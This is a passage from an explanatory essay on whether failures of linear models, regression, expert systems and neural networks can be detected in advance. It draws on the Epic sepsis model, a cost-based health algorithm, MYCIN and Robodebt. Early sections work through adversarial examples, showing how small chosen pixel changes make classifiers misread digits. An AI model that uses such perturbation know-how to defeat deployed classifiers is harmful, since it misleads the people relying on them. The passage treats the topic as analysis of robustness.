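where the w's are the weights and the bars mean that minus signs are ignored. In the loan model the weights add up to 75. If clerical errors never move an input by more than 0.02, they never move the score by more than 1.5 points. A bank that lends to anyone who scores 600 or more can therefore say beforehand that such errors can change its decision only for applicants with scores between 598.5 and 601.5. A clerk can double-check those files.

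Engineers cannot read a comparable bound directly off a neural network. They can calculate a limit for each layer and multiply the limits together, but the result is often too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can at most triple a change, the combined limit is 3¹⁰, or 59,049 times the original change. Changes of 0.02 could then move the score by up to 1,181 points, far more than the loan model's whole range. The true maximum may be much smaller, because the changes that one layer amplifies most may not be the ones the next layer amplifies most, but engineers cannot calculate it from the layer limits alone.

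In either case the bound concerns stability only. A score that barely moves can be wrong all along.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that linear models can be fragile too, so the difference is a less clear advantage for older systems than it seems. The limit on how much small input changes can alter a linear model's output grows with the number of weights, and some linear models have a great many.

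Take a logistic regression that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. It has 784 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. Its weighted sum gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the digit is, say, a 7. Suppose the weights average 0.1 in size, ignoring signs. Someone now changes every pixel by 0.1, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. Each pixel adds about 0.01 on average, and together they shift the log-odds by up to

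784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84.

(The shift is smaller if some pixels are already as bright or as dark as they can be.) If the log-odds rise from −3.92 to +3.92, the model's probability that the digit is a 7 rises from 0.02 to 0.98.

Goodfellow and his co-authors tested a model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6 percent of ordinary digits wrong. When they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased its error, it got 99 percent wrong, though people can still read digits altered by that much. On all ten digits, the same method made a simple linear classifier misread 99.9 percent of images and a neural network 89.4 percent.

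"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that neural networks are vulnerable to altered images because their parts behave almost linearly, but that they can be trained to resist them. After training on both altered and ordinary images, a larger network of the same kind got 17.9 percent of the altered images wrong. A linear model can't learn this resistance, because its output cannot stay constant around each training example and still differ between examples.

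Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the role of the number of inputs because adding more pixels of the same sort to an image increases the size of the original weighted sum as well as the shift. With 40,000 pixels, the shift in the example would be 400, but the log-odds would have started near −200 instead of −3.92, so reversing the label would still take the same change per pixel.

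They tested this by enlarging the digits to 200 by 200 pixels. At both the original and enlarged sizes, linear models misclassified 2.7 percent of the ordinary digits, and making them misclassify 99 percent took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

They also built a case with 10,000 inputs and no fragility. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The linear model learned to ignore the noise, so reversing its label required turning the black half white, which changes the image's true class.

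Tanay and Griffin add that linear models and deep networks are fooled by different things. The changes that defeat the linear digit-reader are visible and make some sense, because they resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a deep network's label for a photograph by adding a pattern that looks like noise and alters each pixel by only 0.007, roughly the smallest step the image format can record. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts further doubt on Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, reporting that networks behave in an unusually non-linear way in the directions that fool them. The linear digit-reader is still fragile, but its fragility may not explain that of networks.

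All these experiments used changes chosen to do the most damage. If each pixel in the worked example moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the effects would mostly cancel. With every weight 0.1 in size, the typical total change would be 0.28 instead of 7.84, and the probability would rise from 0.02 to less than 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise note that random noise often has essentially no effect. Sensitivity to chosen changes is therefore poor evidence about failure on ordinary inputs, which nobody has tampered with. Scorzato replies that nobody can show that harmful images are rare in nature, because nobody can describe the full range of possible natural images. How often such failures occur thus remains an open question, and only measurements on ordinary inputs can narrow it down.

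### AI or the number of inputs

The difference could therefore come from the number of inputs rather than from AI. With 12 inputs and the same weights, the worst shift in the example would be 0.12, which moves the probability only from 0.019 to 0.022. This somewhat understates how far a small model can shift, because a model with 12 inputs usually needs larger weights to tell its cases apart. More importantly, each input to a small model means something to the user, so a clerk may notice that an applicant's income is wrong, while nobody notices that one pixel in an image is slightly too bright.

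However, an auditor can find a linear model's fragile cases no matter how many inputs it has, because she can calculate how close each image is to having its label reversed. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the formula, which divides the absolute value of the weighted sum by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the worked example this is 3.92 / 2.8 = 1.4, which amounts to a change of 0.05 to every pixel. She can do the same for every image in a collection and list those that need the smallest change. For a large network she usually has to search for damaging changes, and a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

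The label "AI" corresponds only loosely to both differences. A linear classifier of photographs can be fragile, but an auditor can calculate where. She could also graph a two-input neural network's output for every input. If a bank replaces a regression on 12 facts about an applicant with a small neural network on the same 12 facts, it may lose little of its ability to say where errors will occur. It loses far more if it has a large network score a recorded interview instead of using those facts.

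## When a regression model's errors can be seen

People who think undetected failure is peculiar to AI say that older systems fail mainly on outliers, so users know when to be careful. Linear regression is a good test of this claim because statisticians have formulas for how far a new case lies from the data and how uncertain its prediction is.

### A straight line through a curve

Suppose an analyst has ten recorded cases in which x is a whole number from 1 to 10 and y is x squared, so y runs from 1 to 100. She does not know this rule and fits a straight line.

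Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The averages are 5.5 for x and 38.5 for y. For each case she multiplies the distance of x from its average by the distance of y from its average, and the ten products add up to 907.5. The squared distances of x from its average add up to 82.5, a quantity that statisticians write as Sxx. The slope is 907.5 / 82.5 = 11. The line has to pass through the point where both variables are average, so the constant is 38.5 − 11 × 5.5 = −22. This gives

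predicted y = 11x − 22.

This line has an R-squared of 0.95 out of a possible 1, which makes it look very good. R-squared, the most common summary of fit, is the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for.

The residuals look much worse. A residual is the recorded value minus the predicted one.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
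| Recorded y | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
| Predicted y | −11 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 33 | 44 | 55 | 66 | 77 | 88 |
| Residual | 12 | 4 | −2 | −6 | −8 | −8 | −6 | −2 | 4 | 12 |

On a graph, the residuals form a U because the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. If the true relation were a straight line with random scatter, positive and negative residuals would usually be mixed together. Here they fall into three blocks of matching signs. Four plus signs and six minus signs can be arranged in 210 orders, and only 10 of those have three blocks or fewer. An analyst who draws the graph will see at once that the relation is curved. She can then add x² as a second input, and least squares will fit all ten cases exactly.

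### Leverage and the prediction interval

Someone asks the analyst for y when x is 20. The line gives 198, but the true value is 400. She has two standard ways to judge how much to trust the prediction before she learns the true value.

One is leverage, which measures how far a case lies from the centre of the data. With a single input, the leverage of a new case x₀ is

h = 1/n + (x₀ − mean)² / Sxx,

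where n is the number of recorded cases. At the average, h is 1/10. At x = 1 and x = 10, the ends of the data, it is 0.35. At x = 20 it is 0.1 + 14.5² / 82.5, or about 2.65. Lecture notes from Dalhousie University give a simple rule: any new case whose leverage exceeds the largest in the data is an extrapolation. By that rule, the analyst should distrust the prediction.

The other is the prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Its formula is

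prediction ± t × s × √(1 + h).

Here s measures the typical size of the residuals. To calculate it, she divides the sum of their squares, 528, by 8 (ten cases minus the two numbers she fitted) and takes the square root, which gives about 8.1. The multiplier t depends on the number of cases and the probability she wants, and is 2.31 for ten cases and 95 percent. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the scatter of individual cases around the line, and h allows for uncertainty about where the line lies.

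At x = 5.5, the interval is the prediction plus or minus about 20. At x = 20, it is 198 plus or minus 36, or 162 to 234. The interval is wider, as it should be for a distant case, but the prediction is off by 202. The interval already misses the true value at x = 12, much closer to the data, where it runs from about 86 to 134 and the true value is 144.

The interval is too narrow because its formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line. The recorded cases contain no random scatter at all, so s measures only the gap between the line and the curve. The formula treats that gap as scatter that stays the same size everywhere, when in fact it grows quickly outside the data. (Some newer methods produce intervals for any type of model without assuming that its equation is right, though they make other assumptions.)

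Leverage does not depend on y, so it can flag a distant case even when the residuals look perfect. If y had been exactly 11x − 22 up to x = 10 and then stayed at 88, every residual would be zero. The prediction at x = 20 would be 198, with a prediction interval of zero width, while the true value would be 88. The residual plot would show no problem, but the leverage at x = 20 would still be 2.65.

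But leverage does not detect a gap in the middle of the data. If the cases from x = 4 to x = 7 are removed, a line refitted to the remaining six predicts about 43 at x = 5.5, where the true value is about 30. That error of 13 is well above the largest residual, about 7. Yet leverage is lowest there, because it measures distance from the average x and not from the nearest recorded case.

### Hidden extrapolation

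With several inputs, a case can be an outlier even though each of its values is ordinary. Statisticians call this hidden extrapolation.

Suppose 100 flats range from 40 to 150 square metres and from two to six rooms, with means of 90 square metres and four rooms and standard deviations of 25 square metres and one room. Larger flats usually have more rooms, with a correlation of 0.9 between size and number of rooms. A flat of 140 square metres with two rooms is within the range of both variables, but the data may contain nothing like it. Past sales then provide little evidence of whether buyers pay for the space or for the rooms, because the two have almost always increased together.

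Mahalanobis distance takes this correlation into account. If a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which a case differs from the two averages, and r is the correlation, the squared distance is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

A flat of 140 square metres with six rooms is two standard deviations above average on both variables, so D² is about 4.2. The flat with two rooms is two above on area and two below on rooms, so D² is 80. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for diagnostic measures in Fit General Linear Model*, the manual for a statistics program, explains high leverage in terms of this distance. The relation is

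h = 1/n + D² / (n − 1),

which gives 0.05 for the flat with six rooms and 0.82 for the flat with two. *Outliers and Influential Observations*, a set of course notes, treats leverage above 2p/n as large, where p is the number of fitted weights including the constant. For this model the limit is 0.06, so the check flags only the flat with two rooms.

A person reading the two values separately could easily miss the problem, and it is harder to spot with more inputs. A model with 12 inputs has 66 pairs to check, and a case can also be unusual in a combination of three or more inputs. The formula extends to any number of inputs, and software can apply it automatically. JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025) describes a statistics program that uses leverage to decide whether a prediction is an extrapolation. Chemists who predict the properties of new compounds often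 screen out such cases before making predictions.

This supports the claim about older systems, because the analyst can warn a user about a particular case before anyone knows the outcome. However, a bank clerk benefits only if the bank has kept the data, or at least the averages and correlations, and runs the check on each applicant.

### Errors on routine cases

The straight line also fails within its own data. At x = 1 it predicts −11, although a square can't be negative, and at x = 10 it is always 12 too low. Both are ordinary inputs with unremarkable leverage. The 95 percent intervals contain the true value in all ten cases, so they don't reveal that the errors follow a pattern. The pattern is visible only in the residuals, and only if someone examines them one by one instead of relying on R-squared.

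A more serious limitation is that residuals compare predictions with the outcomes the analyst recorded, so they cannot show that she recorded the wrong thing. They also describe past cases, and the relation between the predictors and the outcome may have changed since. Two systems from American hospitals show how much these errors can harm ordinary patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Many American hospitals keep their patient records in software made by Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

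The model is a penalised logistic regression that scores patients from 0 to 100. Penalising large weights makes the model follow chance patterns in the data less closely. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

Wong and his co-authors compared the model's scores with what patients' records later showed for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 percent. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

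Set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 percent. About 12 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Only 183 of the flagged stays involved patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two sets of figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Its inputs also included antibiotics, so a doctor who prescribed them on suspicion of sepsis could raise the score.

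Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and changed only which predictions they counted. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also left out scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as a blood culture or an order for antibiotics. Patients' records contain less information early in a stay, which may account for part of the drop, but the model still looked accurate mainly when the count included predictions made after clinicians no longer needed them.

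The system failed on ordinary hospital patients, all of them the kind of case Epic had built it for. Michigan was not among the three health systems that supplied the original data, so differences between hospitals may have made the results worse, but they can't explain a fall from 0.87 to 0.47 among patients at a single hospital.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objection that the researchers in the 2021 study had used a low threshold for alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients. The hospital's threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, and the area under the curve does not depend on any one threshold.

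Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic also denied the model was secret, saying hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. If so, the case shows the limits of a readable equation. An administrator who saw antibiotics among the inputs might have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or reflecting doctors' decisions to treat it. But the hospital had to compare old scores with later diagnoses to learn how often the model failed. The Michigan study was published about three years after the model was released.

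### A sudden change in the patients

A different problem with the same model became visible within weeks of COVID-19 reaching American hospitals in 2020 and changing their mix of patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the model's daily alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. The number of alerts rose by 43 percent even though the number of patients fell by 35 percent.

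In April 2020, after nurses reported that they were getting too many alerts, the University of Michigan's hospital paused them. It had admitted its first patient with COVID-19 between three and four weeks earlier. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

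A check for outliers might not have caught this, because a patient with COVID-19 can have a temperature and breathing rate that the model's builders saw thousands of times in patients with bacterial infections. The disease causing those values had changed. Nurses noticed because extra alerts interrupt their work. A missed case of sepsis produces no alert, which may be one reason the model's low detection rate took so much longer to discover.

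### Later studies of the sepsis model

Later studies found that the model's performance varied widely from place to place. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes one study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that published results for the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. This range supports Scorzato's point that test results are a guide only to cases like those tested.

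In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses gradient-boosted trees. It adds up many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model is harder for a person to read than a regression equation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.65 to 0.84 for the regression and 0.82 to 0.92 for the trees.

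When the researchers set each version to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 7 to 14 percent of the regression's alerts were correct, compared with 13 to 26 percent for the trees.

Epic changed other things when it switched from regression to trees, so the comparison does not show that trees are better. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version had fixed weights, but hospitals train the second on their own patients and use a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. A regression with the same improvements might have done nearly as well.

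Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the second version's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. So users of a less readable model can still learn in advance when to distrust it, if its builders have tested it under those conditions. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original regression.

### A health score that predicted costs

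Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The article does not state what type of model the algorithm used, so it is not a confirmed example of regression failing. It is still relevant because the error came from the choice of what to predict, and a regression can predict the wrong quantity as easily as any other model.

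The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that if equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those identified automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

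The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its builders wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but they trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicts these costs accurately will rank Black patients as healthier than they are.

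The algorithm worked by the standard tests. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995, so the predictions were about right for both groups. An analyst who plotted the residuals, which compare predicted costs with actual costs, would have found little wrong. The patients were not outliers either, since the data included many thousands of them. Hileman and Steele's *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Society of Actuaries, 2016) evaluated ten widely used products. According to Obermeyer and his co-authors, it included this algorithm and judged accuracy by how well each product predicted costs.

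To confirm the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0 percent when it predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions.

The error lasted at least four years, from the latest of these scores to the article's publication in October 2019. It came to light because the researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' medical records. The records gave them a measure of health that did not come from the algorithm. (The hospital's doctors had such records too, but their decisions about whom to enrol corrected only a small part of the bias.)

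The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version of the model that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Researchers have since looked for ways to find such errors with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data, and reports that it could identify which of three outcomes would produce the least bias. The method compares only outcomes that are already recorded, so it cannot identify a better one if a hospital records only costs.

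### What remains of the claim

The claim that regression fails mainly on outliers can mean that outliers have a higher failure rate or that they account for most failures. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases, 50 of them outliers, and gets 40 percent of the outliers and 6 percent of the standard inputs wrong. That makes 20 failures on outliers and 57 on standard inputs. The model is much more likely to be wrong on an outlier, but almost three quarters of its failures are on standard inputs. The rule of thumb about being more careful with outliers can still be good advice, because it depends only on the higher rate. But a user who checked only the outliers would miss most of the errors.

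Some failures of a regression model can be detected in advance. An analyst can calculate that a flat of 140 square metres with two rooms is unlike the flats in her data, and warn people before they rely on the predicted price. She can also use residuals to find a curve that her equation leaves out, if she has enough cases where the relation bends. Both checks are easy to run and well understood, and there is no equally simple equivalent for a neural network that takes photographs as input.

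Neither check would have revealed that a health score was predicting costs. A neural network trained on the same costs would have had the same fault, and an auditor could have exposed it the same way, by asking what the score predicted and comparing it with patients' health. Regression and AI therefore share this kind of failure.

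## When an expert system's errors can be seen

The builders of an expert system usually have no data from which to calculate leverage or a prediction interval, but a user can read the rules behind a conclusion. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It is a good test of how much reading the rules helps, because doctors could call them up during a consultation.

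### A consultation with MYCIN

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a 34-year-old man with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The laboratory had not yet identified the cause, so MYCIN had to infer which bacteria the treatment should cover. The user answered its questions with single words and numbers, reporting, for example, that the man had had neurological symptoms for one day and that a stained sample of his spinal fluid showed no organisms.

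Question 35 was whether he had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed "WHY", and MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. In outline, the rule was:

*If* the patient has meningitis, the infection is bacterial, the stain showed no organisms, he has not had neurosurgery, he is more than ten days old, and he caught the infection in hospital, *then* there is evidence (0.75) that E. coli is a cause.

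The rule also included figures for three other bacteria and the name of the physician who wrote it. The user then typed "HOW" to ask how MYCIN had confirmed two of the conditions. For the patient's age, MYCIN referred back to the answer "34 years". For the claim that the infection was bacterial, it listed seven rules with a certainty beside each, ending with 0.98.

These numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain). They are not probabilities. An expert chooses the factor for each rule, and the program calculates the rest. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains that a rule is only as certain as its least certain condition, which here was apparently the 0.98. When the user answered "yes" to question 35, MYCIN multiplied this by the rule's own factor:

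0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735,

which it printed as 0.74. Another rule, which used the patient's white blood cell count, also pointed to E. coli. When two rules support a conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combines them as

a + b × (1 − a).

The total came to 0.93, so the other rule must have contributed about as much as the first: 0.735 + 0.735 × 0.265 = 0.93.

MYCIN decided that treatment should cover E. coli and three other bacteria. It recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight hours, and showed that it had calculated both doses from the patient's weight of 70 kilograms. (His doctors did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment.)

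MYCIN's explanations came from the computation itself, unlike a language model's. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (1977) points out that printing the rules is a sufficient explanation as long as they show the reason for the conclusion.

A layperson could use these explanations to catch some errors. If someone had entered the weight as 700 kilograms, the dose calculation would have shown it. But a layperson could not tell whether the expert should have written 0.75 or 0.25 in the rule about E. coli.

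Even a physician may need to know more than a rule to judge when it should apply. William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, argues in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules condense an underlying model of disease, and that only this model can support them. For example, a rule might forbid tetracycline for children under eight without including the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. Someone who knew only the rule could not judge when a severe infection justified an exception.

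MYCIN's developers attached reasons to some rules. One rule about fungal meningitis uses the patient's race. Its justification, which a user could ask to see, is that some groups are more susceptible to a particular fungus, with a reference to a 1976 medical article. An auditor looking for rules that depend on race could find this one by reading the rules, then check whether the article supports it.

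### A blind comparison with physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records, including viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Their nine prescriptions and the treatment the patient had actually received made ten prescriptions per case.

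Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which at least five of eight evaluators accepted the prescription, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
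| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, far too little to show that it was better. Ten cases is also a small sample, as Yu and his co-authors acknowledge. The results still suggest that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on cases of this kind. Its prescriptions always covered the organism responsible, if that organism was treatable. The other prescribers together failed to do so seven times, including five times in a case of tuberculous meningitis.

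In the three cases where MYCIN's advice did not win majority approval, it prescribed penicillin alone for bacterial meningitis. Many evaluators wanted a combination of drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. MYCIN was designed to treat this disease, so its contested advice was not limited to outliers.

It is less clear whether this advice was wrong. In one of the three cases, four evaluators prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. If a doctor had asked one of these specialists to check the program's advice, the answer would have depended on which one she asked.

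The evaluators saw only prescriptions, in a standard format that hid their origin. The study therefore measured how good MYCIN's advice was, but did not test whether the system's "WHY" and "HOW" answers helped anyone catch a mistake.

### Brittleness

Programmers call an expert system brittle if it breaks down when a case needs knowledge that its rules lack. In *Speed Bumps*, a chapter of his history of AI, Nilsson applies the word to problems both outside and inside a system's area of expertise. If he is right to include problems inside it, a warning about outliers covers only some of the failures.

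*Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013) retells an anecdote in which the computer scientist John McCarthy entered an imaginary patient who was male and had undergone amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor takes fluid from around a fetus. MYCIN accepted both answers because nobody had programmed it with the fact that men do not get pregnant. It could catch simpler mistakes, though. In the recorded consultation, the user typed "MAEL" for the patient's sex and MYCIN corrected it to "MALE".

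Each of McCarthy's answers is ordinary and only the combination is impossible, as with hidden extrapolation in a regression. A person could identify it as an outlier by simple logic, without measuring any distance. Anyone who knows what amniocentesis is, even without medical training, would see from the list of answers that a male patient could not have had it. The rule trace might not help, because it prints only the conditions of the rules that MYCIN applied, and no rule compared the patient's sex with his tests.

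McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea and the lost fluid must be replaced immediately.

This input was an outlier, because MYCIN was designed for blood infections and meningitis, not gut infections. MYCIN's only defence against unfamiliar bacteria, which a regression lacks, was to reject any organism missing from its list. If a user entered the organism that causes Legionnaires' disease, for example, it displayed "unrecognized response", so the user could see that it could not deal with the case. But the cholera bacterium was on the list, so the program went ahead.

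A layperson reading the rule trace would have found nothing wrong. The trace would have linked a bacterium to a drug that kills it, and both steps were correct. The mistake was leaving out fluids, which only someone who already knew how to treat cholera would notice. McCarthy expected a physician to know this and look elsewhere for the rest of the treatment.

McCarthy also explains why MYCIN could not have supplied it. The program could reason about things such as bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. Because it could not represent death, it could have no rule comparing how fast a drug works with how fast a disease kills. McCarthy adds that MYCIN never compared one patient with another, so making it learn from experience would have been hard. Its next recommendation would have been the same even if a hundred patients had died after the same advice.

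McCarthy says that MYCIN does reasonably well if its user has common sense and understands its limits. Detecting an error therefore depends on the user. A physician could have caught the mistake about cholera without reading any of MYCIN's rules, but a layperson could have missed it even after reading them all.

Rules can also react sharply to small differences, even on routine cases. MYCIN treats a fact as "known" only if its certainty is above 0.2, a threshold that Shortliffe says was chosen by trial. If a rule applies only when some fact is not known, a certainty of 0.20 leaves the rule at full strength and 0.21 switches it off. A linear model has no such jumps unless someone adds a cutoff to its score. However, an auditor can find the thresholds by reading the rules and then ask users to double-check answers close to them.

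### How builders checked their rules

MYCIN's developers and their colleagues also looked for errors before any patient was involved. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised on chemotherapy at Stanford. For each decision, the checker drew up a table of every combination of conditions that the relevant rules used and listed which rules applied to it. It then looked for four kinds of fault:

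- Two rules *conflict* if they apply to the same case but reach incompatible conclusions.
- Two rules are *redundant* if they apply to the same case and reach the same conclusion.
- One rule *subsumes* another if both reach the same conclusion but the other has extra conditions.
- A rule is *missing* if some combination of conditions has no rule.

In one example, the dose of a cancer drug depended on three yes-or-no questions: whether blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. The answers can combine in eight ways. A program that checked the expert system's rules found one pair of rules in conflict, one redundant pair and two combinations that no rule covered. It then proposed a rule for a missing combination and left the dose blank for an expert to fill in.

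In a system that adds up evidence, a redundant rule makes a conclusion look too certain. If someone enters a rule with a certainty factor of 0.7 twice, MYCIN's formula gives 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91, although no new evidence has come in.

Later programs looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes one, CHECK, which also detects circular rules and conditions that can never be met. Rules are circular if, for example, one concludes that an infection is bacterial because the patient needs antibiotics, and another concludes that the patient needs antibiotics because the infection is bacterial. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, call such faults anomalies and treat them as strong signs of an error.

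An auditor cannot run these checks on a neural network, because it contains no separate rules to compare. The checks also need no record of past cases, so builders could use them before an expert system was ready for testing. They give expert systems an advantage over both AI and regression.

But the checks only compare rules with one another, so they can miss a rule that is medically wrong. One ONCOCIN rule set a dose of 250 milligrams per square metre of the patient's body surface. If the expert had wrongly written 450, the table would still have had exactly one rule for that combination, and the checker would have found no error. The checks also miss any factor that the rules leave out. If the dose should depend on the patient's kidneys but no rule mentions them, the table has no column for them. MYCIN's builders would have missed the need for fluids in cholera in the same way.

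The checker also could not identify which gaps mattered. Suwa and colleagues note that some combinations, such as a pregnant male, need no rule because they cannot occur, but an expert has to tell the program this. They planned to record such facts for later checks. A similar record in MYCIN might have let it reject McCarthy's imaginary patient, but only if someone had thought to include the relevant fact.

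To go beyond consistency, builders need a specification, an independent statement of what the system should do in each case. Software engineers normally start with one and test the finished program against it. The developers of AI programs, including many expert systems, often have nothing close to a complete specification. ONCOCIN was a partial exception, because it followed written treatment protocols that stated when to change a dose. Nobody had a comparable document for treating meningitis before the laboratory has identified the cause, and the even split among Yu's evaluators suggests that specialists could not have agreed on one. (Even with a specification, builders cannot test every possible combination of answers.)

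Some decisions have a nearly complete specification, because a law states how officials must make them. If readable rules are enough to prevent undetected failure, they should work best for these decisions.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to reclaim money from people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The scheme automatically took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and assumed they earned that amount every fortnight. This central rule did not come from an expert's judgement, so Robodebt was not strictly an expert system, but anyone could state the rule in a sentence.

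If a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, the rule averages her 26,000 dollars over the whole year and treats her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights. She correctly reported no income while claiming benefits, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100. With an income of 1,000 dollars she would have been entitled to only 50 dollars, so she seems to have been overpaid by 450 dollars each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a false debt of 5,850 dollars.

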